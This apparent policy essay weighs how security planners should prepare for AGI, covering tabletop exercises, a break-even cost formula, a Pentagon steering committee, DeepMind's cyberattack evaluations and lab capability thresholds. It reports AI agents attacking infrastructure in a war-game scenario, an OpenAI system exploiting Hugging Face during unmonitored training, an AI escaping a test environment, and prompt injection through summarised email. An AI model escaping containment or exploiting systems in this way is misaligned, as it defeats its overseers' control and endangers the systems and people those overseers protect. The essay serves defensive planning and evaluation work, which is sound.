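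The Robot Insurgency scenario, run four times, is closer to the work of a security team. It begins with a massive cyberattack that the government can't trace. About a week later in game time, investigators establish that uncontrolled AI agents are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and damaging economies and armed forces, with no known motive. Smith and colleagues report that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Participants therefore wanted above all to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought current capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

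Participants therefore favoured preparing in advance. They wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, though they weren't sure where the government would find them, since most work for private companies. They also wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a detailed plan, which they believed the United States lacked, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines.

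RAND has used the same method for biological threats. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, based on a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed an exercise about a less exotic crisis for senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each session, 15 to 20 people played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government has backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competing model appears with the same abilities, few safety constraints and open weights, which means anyone can download and run it, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

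*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials in the exercises spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. They couldn't decide what to protect first because their agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed public systems were. They also depended on the AI model's developer to judge the model's dangers, although the developer had an interest in playing them down.

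The wish lists from the American and European exercises overlap a good deal, although nothing in the European scenario required AGI. This suggests the preparations are useful against a wide range of AI systems, but the evidence is weaker because RAND used the same "Day After" method for both. The exercises also can't show that a crisis is likely, since the designers decided that one would happen. Participants never had to pay for anything they asked for. Almost anyone in a simulated cyberattack would like better backups, but the exercises don't show which ones are worth buying before an attack that may never come.

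### When an early start pays

A simple calculation helps with that question. Suppose a protective measure costs C, and an organisation could start on it now or later. Starting now averts a loss L if the dangerous capability arrives before a later start could be finished. Call the probability of this p. On average, an early start saves p × L and costs C, so it pays when

p > C/L

To use invented figures, if the loss would be $50 million, a $2 million measure is worth buying when p is above 2/50, or 4 percent, and a $20 million measure only when p is above 40 percent. Two managers who put p at 10 percent and 35 percent disagree sharply about AI, but both should buy the $2 million measure and neither should buy the $20 million one. If the second manager's estimate rises to 45 percent, they will disagree about what to buy, but only about the $20 million measure. The date of AGI therefore matters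 only for measures that are expensive compared with the loss they would prevent.

A survey reported in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gives a rough idea of what officials believe. Dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the US Defense Department. A 10 percent chance would easily justify the $2 million measure but fall well short of justifying the other. But p is specific to one measure and one period, so nobody can simply copy it from a survey about losing control or from a forecast of AGI.

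The value of p depends on lead time. For a patch that takes a week, p is tiny, because the capability would have to arrive within that week. The same forecast of AGI gives a much larger p for a company that needs six years to complete work on its control systems. If it waited for a clear warning, which it expects one year ahead, it would be exposed for five years.

The formula leaves out several things, and some of them change the answer a great deal:

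- **Benefits that don't depend on AI progress.** Backup systems also help after a flood or an ordinary break-in. If these benefits are worth B, the early start pays when p > (C − B)/L. With B at $12 million, the threshold for the $20 million measure falls from 40 percent to 16.
- **Measures that fail.** A defence designed in 2026 may not stop the AI of 2032. If it has only a 50 percent chance of working against the new capability, the threshold doubles, from 16 percent to 32.
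- **Spending that would come anyway.** A company that would replace its control systems in three years regardless doesn't save $20 million by waiting. At 5 percent interest it saves about $3 million, which brings the threshold down to about 6 percent.
- **The size of the loss.** If L could be anything from $10 million to $100 million, the threshold for the $2 million measure ranges from 20 percent to 2. An organisation may know as little about L as about the date of AGI.

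The formula also treats a guaranteed cost of $2 million as equal to a 4 percent chance of losing $50 million. If a $50 million loss would bankrupt a company, it might reasonably pay more than $2 million to avoid that risk, as people do when they buy insurance.

Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a formula. They would have security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a dangerous capability that catches a government unprepared would do substantially more harm than building evaluation facilities too early. In the terms used above, they are claiming that C/L is small. That is very plausible for a team of experts who test AI models. The same claim would need a separate argument for rebuilding a national power grid, where C runs to billions.

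### The objection that this justifies any spending

Critics can object that the unequal-costs argument justifies every proposal if the assumed loss is large enough, so it doesn't help planners choose between proposals. If a planner thinking about national catastrophe raises the loss to $50 billion, as one easily might, the $20 million measure is worth its cost at any probability above 0.04 percent. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an AGI crisis in a given three-year period is 0.04 percent or a tenth of that. Sarma and colleagues state this objection themselves, and they add that money spent on speculative scenarios is no longer available for present problems.

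Passing the test shows that a measure is better than doing nothing, but planners usually have to choose between measures. Say a hospital group has $20 million to spend. An AGI measure with p at 45 percent and L at $50 million is worth $22.5 million on average, so it passes. But separating the hospital's networks might prevent a ransomware attack that has an 80 percent chance of happening and would cost $30 million. That project is worth $24 million on average, and the group can't afford both.

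Early preparation can also do harm beyond the money spent on it. Sarma and colleagues mention rules whose compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, barriers to open-source development, and restrictions that hinder the use of today's AI for defence. These harms are spread thinly over many people and appear late, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. A catastrophe is easier to picture, so officials may give it too much weight.

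The usual reply is to begin with measures that are useful on any timeline. Sarma and colleagues distinguish these from measures that make sense only if AGI comes early, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements, and would prioritise the first kind regardless of when people expect AGI. Their examples for governments are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. RAND's centre calls such measures "no regret" investments. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly wants resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy.

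This answers the objection but weakens the position. If a measure is worth its price without AGI, so that B is already larger than C, a manager who believed that AGI was a century away would buy it too. The assumption of general capabilities matters for measures whose everyday benefits cover much but not all of their cost, like the backup system above, where they cover $12 million of $20 million. It can also change the design of things that an organisation is already buying. A power company that is replacing its control systems can ask for a way to run the plant by hand if it can no longer trust its network, and this will generally be cheaper to build in at the start than to add in 2033.

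### The measures it recommends

Most of the measures supporters propose are ordinary. The table lists the main proposals for security planners and what use each would have if AGI came late or never.

| Measure | Proposed by | Use without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure | Participants in Smith and colleagues | Any large cyberattack or power failure |
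| Experts who can analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly and help trace an attack | Participants in Smith and colleagues and Shamir and colleagues | Attacks that use today's models |
| A plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems | Participants in Smith and colleagues | Ordinary break-ins |
| A review of how exposed public systems are to AI-enabled attacks | Participants in Shamir and colleagues | Finds weaknesses that any attacker could use |
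| Agreed ways to get information from AI developers and to act with allies | Participants in Shamir and colleagues | Misuse of current models |
| Security for an organisation's own AI systems from design to retirement | Walden and colleagues | Theft of data, tampering with AI tools |
| Common security standards for AI, and training for policymakers | Walden and colleagues | Safer use of AI that companies already have |

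Most of these measures would seem ordinary to a security manager. The expensive ones are the backup systems and any infrastructure that the reviews show to be beyond repair, and for those the date of AGI still matters.

### What governments have done

US law now requires the Pentagon to plan for AGI. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, ordered the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in July 2025, in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). The final name omits "General", but the act's text still refers to AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) also described it as an AGI committee.

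AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the act's requirements for the committee. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It must also analyse which technologies could lead to such systems, assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and develop ways to defend against its use. This is close to what supporters of early planning ask for. However, Lawfare notes that the act doesn't define AGI, so the committee will have to decide what it is planning for.

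Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Its members are busy and may hand the work to subordinates with less authority. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to stress the committee's importance for competition with China and ask for a briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

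By 30 June, no public information showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether the committee had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either, so the lack of an announcement proves little. The law does require it to publish the unclassified part of the January report, which should show how seriously the members took the task. The committee then has until its mandate expires at the end of 2027 to put any of the report into practice.

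Other evidence suggests that the Pentagon has been short of staff for this work. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. In June, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" within the Defense Department.

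The executive branch has put more energy into acquiring advanced AI than into defending against it. In an AI strategy memo of January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. In June, a presidential memo directed national security agencies to speed up their use of AI, and the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build close relationships with frontier AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). These relationships could also help with defence, since participants in the RAND exercises expected to need the companies' experts.

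In late September the White House issued an executive order on what it calls "super intelligence" and announced an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A new Super Intelligence Force will carry out the accord with six frontier developers, and *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the government may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. The new term is a poor guide to what officials expect from the technology. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that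 some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

Elsewhere, governments have mostly held exercises. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, hosted a full-day session in spring 2025 with the think tank CIGI, which published the report *AI National Security Scenarios*. Britain's AI Security Institute helped develop the exercise for German, Dutch and French officials.

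*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) calls for an official report on the European Union's preparedness, a task closer to the American committee's. The report's authors would present it to the heads of government in the European Council. The paper's abstract defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work (RAND, 2025). The paper recommends completing the report within six months if possible, because AGI may be near and each month spent writing leaves one less for carrying out the recommendations.

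## The case that readiness to assess AGI matters more than its date

The Pentagon's committee has to plan for AGI without a legal definition of it. Rohrer's position largely avoids that problem, because a test for a specific danger, such as the ability to break into computer networks, needs no definition of AGI and is as useful in 2040 as in 2027. The position therefore appeals to security managers who distrust the forecasts, but they still have to know what to measure and have enough time to learn how to measure it.

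### What Rohrer's criterion compares

Rohrer pictured the ability to measure AI's capabilities and the ability to control them as two curves that have to move together. ITPro quoted him as wanting to measure the capabilities that emerge "as a collection, call it AGI". On this view, AGI is only a name for whatever the tests find, so there is no threshold whose date anyone needs to predict.

Either measurement or control can get ahead of the other. If measurement is ahead, a company knows that its model can do something dangerous but can't prevent it. If control is ahead, the company restricts the model without knowing whether the restrictions are necessary or sufficient. A bank that keeps an untested AI assistant away from its payment system loses some convenience, but that is usually the less harmful mistake. Rohrer seemed more worried about control falling behind, since he said that keeping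 control would be really important as systems became more complex and autonomous.

He gave an example of how hard that can be. Engineers normally keep the instructions that run a system apart from the data that passes through it, a principle called control and data plane separation. When Rohrer brings security staff and data scientists together to discuss this, the data scientists object that AI models don't work that way. A language model processes instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in an email it is summarising as a command. A company can measure this weakness quite precisely without being able to cure it completely.

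Resistance to such attacks is also hard to measure. Flynn told the panel that DeepMind ranks models by how well they resist them, but that the ranking doesn't always match the risks the models pose in real use, where they can call other software and attackers can reach them indirectly. Rohrer wanted organisations to evaluate the whole system around a model, and to keep evaluating it after deploying it.

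### A range of futures and observable triggers

Sarma and colleagues build a planning method on a similar idea. They would have officials ask how to prepare for a range of possible AI futures instead of when AGI will arrive. A good strategy would let a government change its objectives, respond to developments it hadn't anticipated and withstand shocks. The first two abilities matter most when time is short, because even a sound investment may not suit a much faster pace of change.

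Forecasts can still help with this kind of planning if they show what a decision would change. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance is of little use to an official unless the forecast also shows whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance.

The plans then need reassessment triggers, which are observable events that planners agree in advance will prompt a review. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: an AI system showing it can complete several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either event would mean plans based on a late date for AGI need revision.

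The first trigger may be close. Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, and in December 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Reaching 80 hours takes four doublings. That would take until about April 2028 at one doubling every seven months, the pace METR originally measured for the years since 2019, or until about April 2027 at one every four months, the pace the AI Futures Project adopted this spring. However, a time horizon is the length of task that a model completes only half the time, and few managers would say that an employee who fails half their projects can do the job. Planners should write a success rate into the trigger now to avoid a dispute over whether it has been met.

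The second trigger is harder to observe. The laboratories hold the best evidence of how much AI research is automated, such as code logs and internal productivity figures. Sarma and colleagues note that a laboratory may not want to be the only one publishing such figures, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators. The figures would also be ambiguous, since more automation might speed up progress or might only maintain the present pace. A planner outside the laboratories could therefore adopt this trigger and never learn that AI had met it.

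Sarma and colleagues also warn against triggers that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached the top of tests that their designers expected to last for years, and none of these events alone changed policy much. People find it hard to specify a meaningful level of capability in advance, they dispute its significance when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances. A trigger should therefore lead officials to reopen the plan without fixing their response in advance. The weakness of this approach is that officials can discuss the plan and do nothing. Planners could reduce that risk by deciding beforehand who has to meet, how soon, and how much they can spend.

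Of the indicators that Sarma and colleagues would track, the most relevant to security planners is performance on tasks such as hacking and work with dangerous pathogens. Evaluators need access to models before release, because the danger can begin before a model goes on sale, and they need to test often. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described AI models as having broad knowledge in these areas but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone. By September that description was out of date for cyberattacks.

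### How Google DeepMind assesses cyberattack capabilities

When Rohrer called for a framework, Flynn had already helped to write one. Four weeks before the panel, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) announced a DeepMind method for judging how much AI could help attackers. Flynn also co-wrote the full paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). He evidently saw no conflict between treating 2030 as a plausible date for AGI and building tests that work whatever the date, so the two panellists' views are compatible.

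Rodriguez and colleagues think the main danger is that AI could make the expensive parts of an attack cheap. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, can take experts months, which has kept many criminals from trying. DeepMind would track the cost of a set of typical cyberattacks as AI improves, which the paper compares to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

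To fill the basket, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued and which came from over 20 countries. They also used records of breaches from Mandiant, which Google owns, and a think tank's database of major incidents. From these they chose seven types of attack that are common, do serious damage and could benefit from AI:

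- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a website or network with traffic
- interception of communications between two parties
- SQL injection, which tricks a website into running commands on its database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about

The researchers next looked for the parts of an attack that cost the most. They divided attacks into seven stages, following a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, and recruited ten of Google's own offensive security experts to price thirteen serious attacks from 2010 onwards, including the WannaCry ransomware and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The experts estimated how many working days and how much money a median expert at Google would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted the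 working days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and they called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 percent of the total cost.

The table gives the average share of the cost for each stage, with an example of AI misuse that Google had recorded.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Recorded use of AI | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | Looking up an organisation's staff | 19% |
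| Weaponisation | Builds the tools for the attack | Adding encryption to malware | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | Making fraudulent business emails more persuasive | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to get in | Attacking routers | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | Installing an Outlook plug-in unnoticed | 3% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | Writing code to read Windows logs remotely | 6% |
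| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys data | Automating theft from Gmail accounts | 18% |

These shares make it possible to estimate how much AI matters at each stage. If a stage accounts for a share s of an attack's cost, and AI cuts the cost of that stage by a fraction r, the whole attack becomes cheaper by

s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + s₇r₇

An AI model that halved the cost of weaponisation would make an average attack 18 percent cheaper, while one that eliminated the cost of installation would make it only 3 percent cheaper. These estimates are rough, since excluding one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, lowers the average cost of the last stage from $525,000 to $16,500. The formula also understates the help to beginners, who may be unable to complete a stage, however much they spend, until AI does it for them.

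DeepMind tested for these savings with 50 challenges from the company Pattern Labs. Pattern Labs doesn't publish them, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data. In each challenge, the model has at most 30 commands to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. To reach it, the model may have to exploit a flaw, avoid detection or work its way through a simulated network, for example.

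DeepMind tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40 percent in challenges about hiding an attack, 30 percent in malware development, 11 percent in gathering information and 6 percent in exploiting flaws. It often got the syntax of commands wrong, invented options that didn't exist, or kept trying small variations of an approach that had failed. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that this model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities, and thought the AI of the time mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

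For defenders, the pattern of results is more useful than the total. The model did best at avoiding detection, which most earlier tests had neglected, so a company might spend next on finding intruders already inside its network. Red teams, which test an organisation's defences by attacking them, can use the results to imitate a particular enemy more realistically. DeepMind's example is APT42, an Iranian state espionage group that targets activists, journalists and academics. A red team would copy the group's known methods and add AI at the stages where it helped in the tests. A company can also compare possible defences by how much each adds to the cost of an AI-assisted attack.

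Using test scores to estimate how much work a model saves an attacker still requires judgement, because a model that solves 40 percent of the puzzles about hiding doesn't necessarily save 40 percent of the work of hiding. The scores also go out of date quickly. On a similar exercise, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). But DeepMind can repeat its procedure with every new model, and no step requires a date for AGI or a definition of it.

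### Thresholds that don't mention AGI

AI laboratories connect such tests to decisions through capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says its members mostly use these thresholds for cyber risk because the alternatives have drawbacks. The computing power used to develop a model is easier to measure, but more of it doesn't always mean more danger. Estimating the risk itself would be more direct, but nobody can do it reliably. The members' thresholds typically concern a model's ability to give people with little expertise substantial help with sophisticated attacks, or to carry out whole attacks without human involvement.

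OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) described in May as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

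In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the Critical level for the first time. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, tightened the model's protection and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It restricted Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

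OpenAI declared "the AGI era" two days later, when it launched the model, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The safeguards had started four weeks before that declaration.

Other laboratories do much the same. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and applies some safeguards before a model reaches them. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels. According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a proportionate assessment when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

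A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it doubles the rate of AI progress, so that two years of advances at the 2018 to 2024 pace would take one year. Anthropic (2026) reworded the threshold in April because readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is probably easier.

These thresholds are narrower than AGI but share some of its vagueness. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that its members haven't agreed on how much help to an attacker is "significant" or what counts as state-of-the-art protection. Its members also pay more attention to unskilled attackers than to skilled and well-funded ones, who may be able to do the most harm. Laboratories also change their thresholds. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and the last changed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A planner who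 ties a trigger to a laboratory's threshold should check periodically that it hasn't changed.

Rohrer's employer, Nvidia, also had such a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Nvidia among eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development. Nvidia isn't among the nine that address how often to evaluate a model, or the seven that address how to bring out a model's full abilities in testing. By that comparison, its policy was more explicit about control than about measurement.

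### Measurement and control could fall behind together

Taken literally, Rohrer's criterion requires measurement and control to move together, but doesn't require either to keep up with capability. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone could score all three on one scale. This year AI's capability is 100, tests detect 90 of it, and safeguards can handle 88. Three years later capability is 200, tests detect 120, and safeguards can handle 118. The gap between measurement and control is still 2, so the criterion still holds. But the capability that nobody can control has grown from 12 to 82, and tests miss 80 of that 82.

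Rohrer was speaking on a panel rather than writing a standard, and he probably meant that tests should capture what the systems can really do. His criterion then also requires measurement to keep up with capability, which is difficult to check because nobody can directly observe what the tests miss.

Developers can partly solve this problem by letting uncertainty trigger safeguards. OpenAI began restricting Astra when it couldn't rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it was confident that Astra had reached it. Anthropic did something similar. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It didn't have to rely on that judgement alone, because it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future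 model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In the invented example, a developer that can't tell whether capability is 120 or 200 would protect against 200.

OpenAI acknowledged that this caution, by limiting Astra's cyber capabilities, would also prevent some companies and government agencies from fixing weaknesses in their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The caution also works only for dangers that a developer has thought of and can test for. OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if it meets five criteria, including that the danger is measurable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI has a separate category for less understood risks that need more research, but Rohrer's criterion still misses dangers that nobody can measure yet.

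Real incidents offer a check that doesn't depend on the tests. Before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, an OpenAI system other than Astra exploited Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools. An organisation that adopts Rohrer's approach should therefore reconsider its plans in response to incidents as well as test scores. If models keep doing damage at levels that the tests rate as manageable, either measurement or control has fallen behind capability, even if the two curves match closely.

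### The date limits the time for building the framework

If an assessment framework takes three years to build and the dangerous capability arrives in two, the framework will not be ready in time. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their preparations would come too late on the shortest timelines, and they see the same problem with their own method. They write that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, governments may have to make the most important decisions before they have the evidence they are waiting for.

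OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how this can happen even to a company that starts early. It published its first thresholds in December 2023, well before any model came near them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the April 2025 version observed that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months later it needed a response, and for two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release. As of 18 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and many other tasks involving Astra were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure environments. The new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored.

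In Rohrer's terms, measurement had got ahead of control. His supporters can reply that the framework worked, because it revealed the gap and the company slowed down until its safeguards could catch up. This is a good reply, since it shows that a developer that isn't ready can partly choose the date by postponing its next capability, though delay has drawbacks. But OpenAI can't pause its competitors' training runs, and for most organisations that have to defend themselves, such as hospitals, other people decide the date.

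Security teams can still shorten the lead time for an assessment. DeepMind built its cyber framework by adapting an existing model of attacks, using incident records that Google already held, and obtaining its challenges from another company. A security team could borrow much of this and have a rough assessment running long before a power company could replace its control systems.

Another way to gain time is to prepare for the level above the current one. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level. DeepMind's tracked levels serve a similar purpose. This still requires a forecast, but it is about the next model instead of AGI, and the developer finds out within months whether it was right.

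Rohrer's claim that the framework matters more than the date is therefore more convincing than his comfort with any timeline. Managers need a way to assess new models and should start now, whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2045. Those who expect it in 2028 should settle for borrowed tests and a plan for cutting off an AI system's access at short notice, while those who expect it in 2045 have time to develop better tests and train people to run them.

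## The case for building defence on the threats that already exist

Security managers who adopt Rohrer's approach still have to decide what to protect while they build their tests. Many practitioners would spend first on defending against attacks that already happen and securing the AI systems that companies already run. Some argue that attackers do serious harm without AGI, others argue that AGI is too ill-defined to plan for, and others argue that the authority organisations give to AI agents matters more than the agents' intelligence. A manager can accept any one of these arguments without accepting the others.

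### Attackers do harm without AGI

In *Secure What Is Already Here* (2026), the cybersecurity practitioner Rob T. Lee writes that the field's job is to "secure what is already here", not to predict whether humanity will exist in five years. Lee was reacting to a September briefing at which Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra warned US senators about the dangers of AI. None of the three had made a career in cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. When an AI system breaks out of a test environment, Lee wants trained investigators to treat the escape like any other break-in, with a timeline, evidence and containment. Safety researchers would define how the system should behave, and security staff would test the controls around it.

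Criminals already have useful AI tools. Black Hat MEA's *Attackers don’t need AGI*, which draws on the International AI Safety Report 2026, notes that underground markets sell AI-enabled ransomware and that an attacker needs only enough capability to find one weak link. A criminal can make the important decisions and use AI to write and translate phishing emails. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* concludes from cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. All the cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on its stronger, more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos models. The report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, but it shows that attackers can do a lot without the best models.

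Some practitioners also doubt the catastrophic scenarios. Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within six to 12 months through a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. *AI Security Risks* (Brenner, 2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), replied that this assumes three decades of security controls would fail, including monitoring, separated networks and coordinated action against botnets. Martin added that nobody had explained how one swarm could keep control of so many different systems.

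Lee also argues that an AI botnet would cost more to run than a conventional one. The Mirai botnet, which made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for most of a day in 2016, ran on hijacked cameras and video recorders that cost the attacker nothing. An AI botnet would need either a subscription that the provider can shut off, or chips and electricity. This argument is weaker than Martin's, because attackers can steal computing power too. In the one real case Lee discusses, the attack on Hugging Face, the agents ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Lee cites the $400,000 that METR and Redwood Research spent reconstructing the attack, but the cost of an investigation is weak evidence of what an attacker would pay.

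Present harm makes present defence urgent, but it doesn't follow that slow projects, such as the power company's, can wait.

### A milestone that planners can't use

Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that the arrival of AGI would give planners nothing to act on. A useful milestone has to be visible and has to change something soon. The Manhattan Project had one, because nobody could doubt a nuclear explosion and the bomb helped to end a war. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI lacks both properties, and they find a fault in each common kind of definition:

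- Some definitions rest on effects in the world, such as the one in OpenAI's charter. No laboratory can test for this, because the answer depends on what society allows. An AI system can't replace a medical researcher, for example, if nobody lets it run experiments on people.
- Other definitions require humanlike understanding or reasoning. Researchers can't observe these directly, and developers have repeatedly built systems that pass behavioural tests, such as the Turing test, without them.
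- The most common definitions use test scores, which encourage developers to build systems that score well and may be of little practical use.

Some conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect. OpenAI's declaration of "the AGI era" fits this view, since the company had already tightened its safeguards.

Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, also thinks the concept of AGI distracts from ordinary problems. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) says definitions are "all over the map" and worries more about armed forces that trust automation too much, or officers who lose skills by depending on it. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2030, or even 2041, at approximately zero. But this estimate is for a single system that exceeds people in all cognitive areas, which is about the hardest definition anyone uses, so it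 has almost no bearing on a system that can only break into networks.

A concept as vague as AGI can still include specific dangers. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems at an accelerating pace. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong about it, and they want early warning of it. Such a warning would be the kind of reassessment trigger that Sarma and colleagues propose. Narayanan and Kapoor's admission matters more now than it did in 2025, because METR estimates that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research.

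They also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, but they acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026) that attackers don't face the same delay. Their security argument therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares.

### Intelligence and authority

For SecurityWeek's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), Kevin Townsend interviewed dozens of security practitioners, researchers, analysts and vendors. Yichuan Zhang, the head of Boltzbit, said most researchers still consider true AGI "decades away". Aaron Sant-Miller of the consultancy Booz Allen thought it would take many more major breakthroughs. Ted Miracco, the head of Approov, said AGI "isn't far off" and people might reach it without noticing. Marcel Folaron, the head of Cochat, said anyone who claims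 to know the timeline is guessing.

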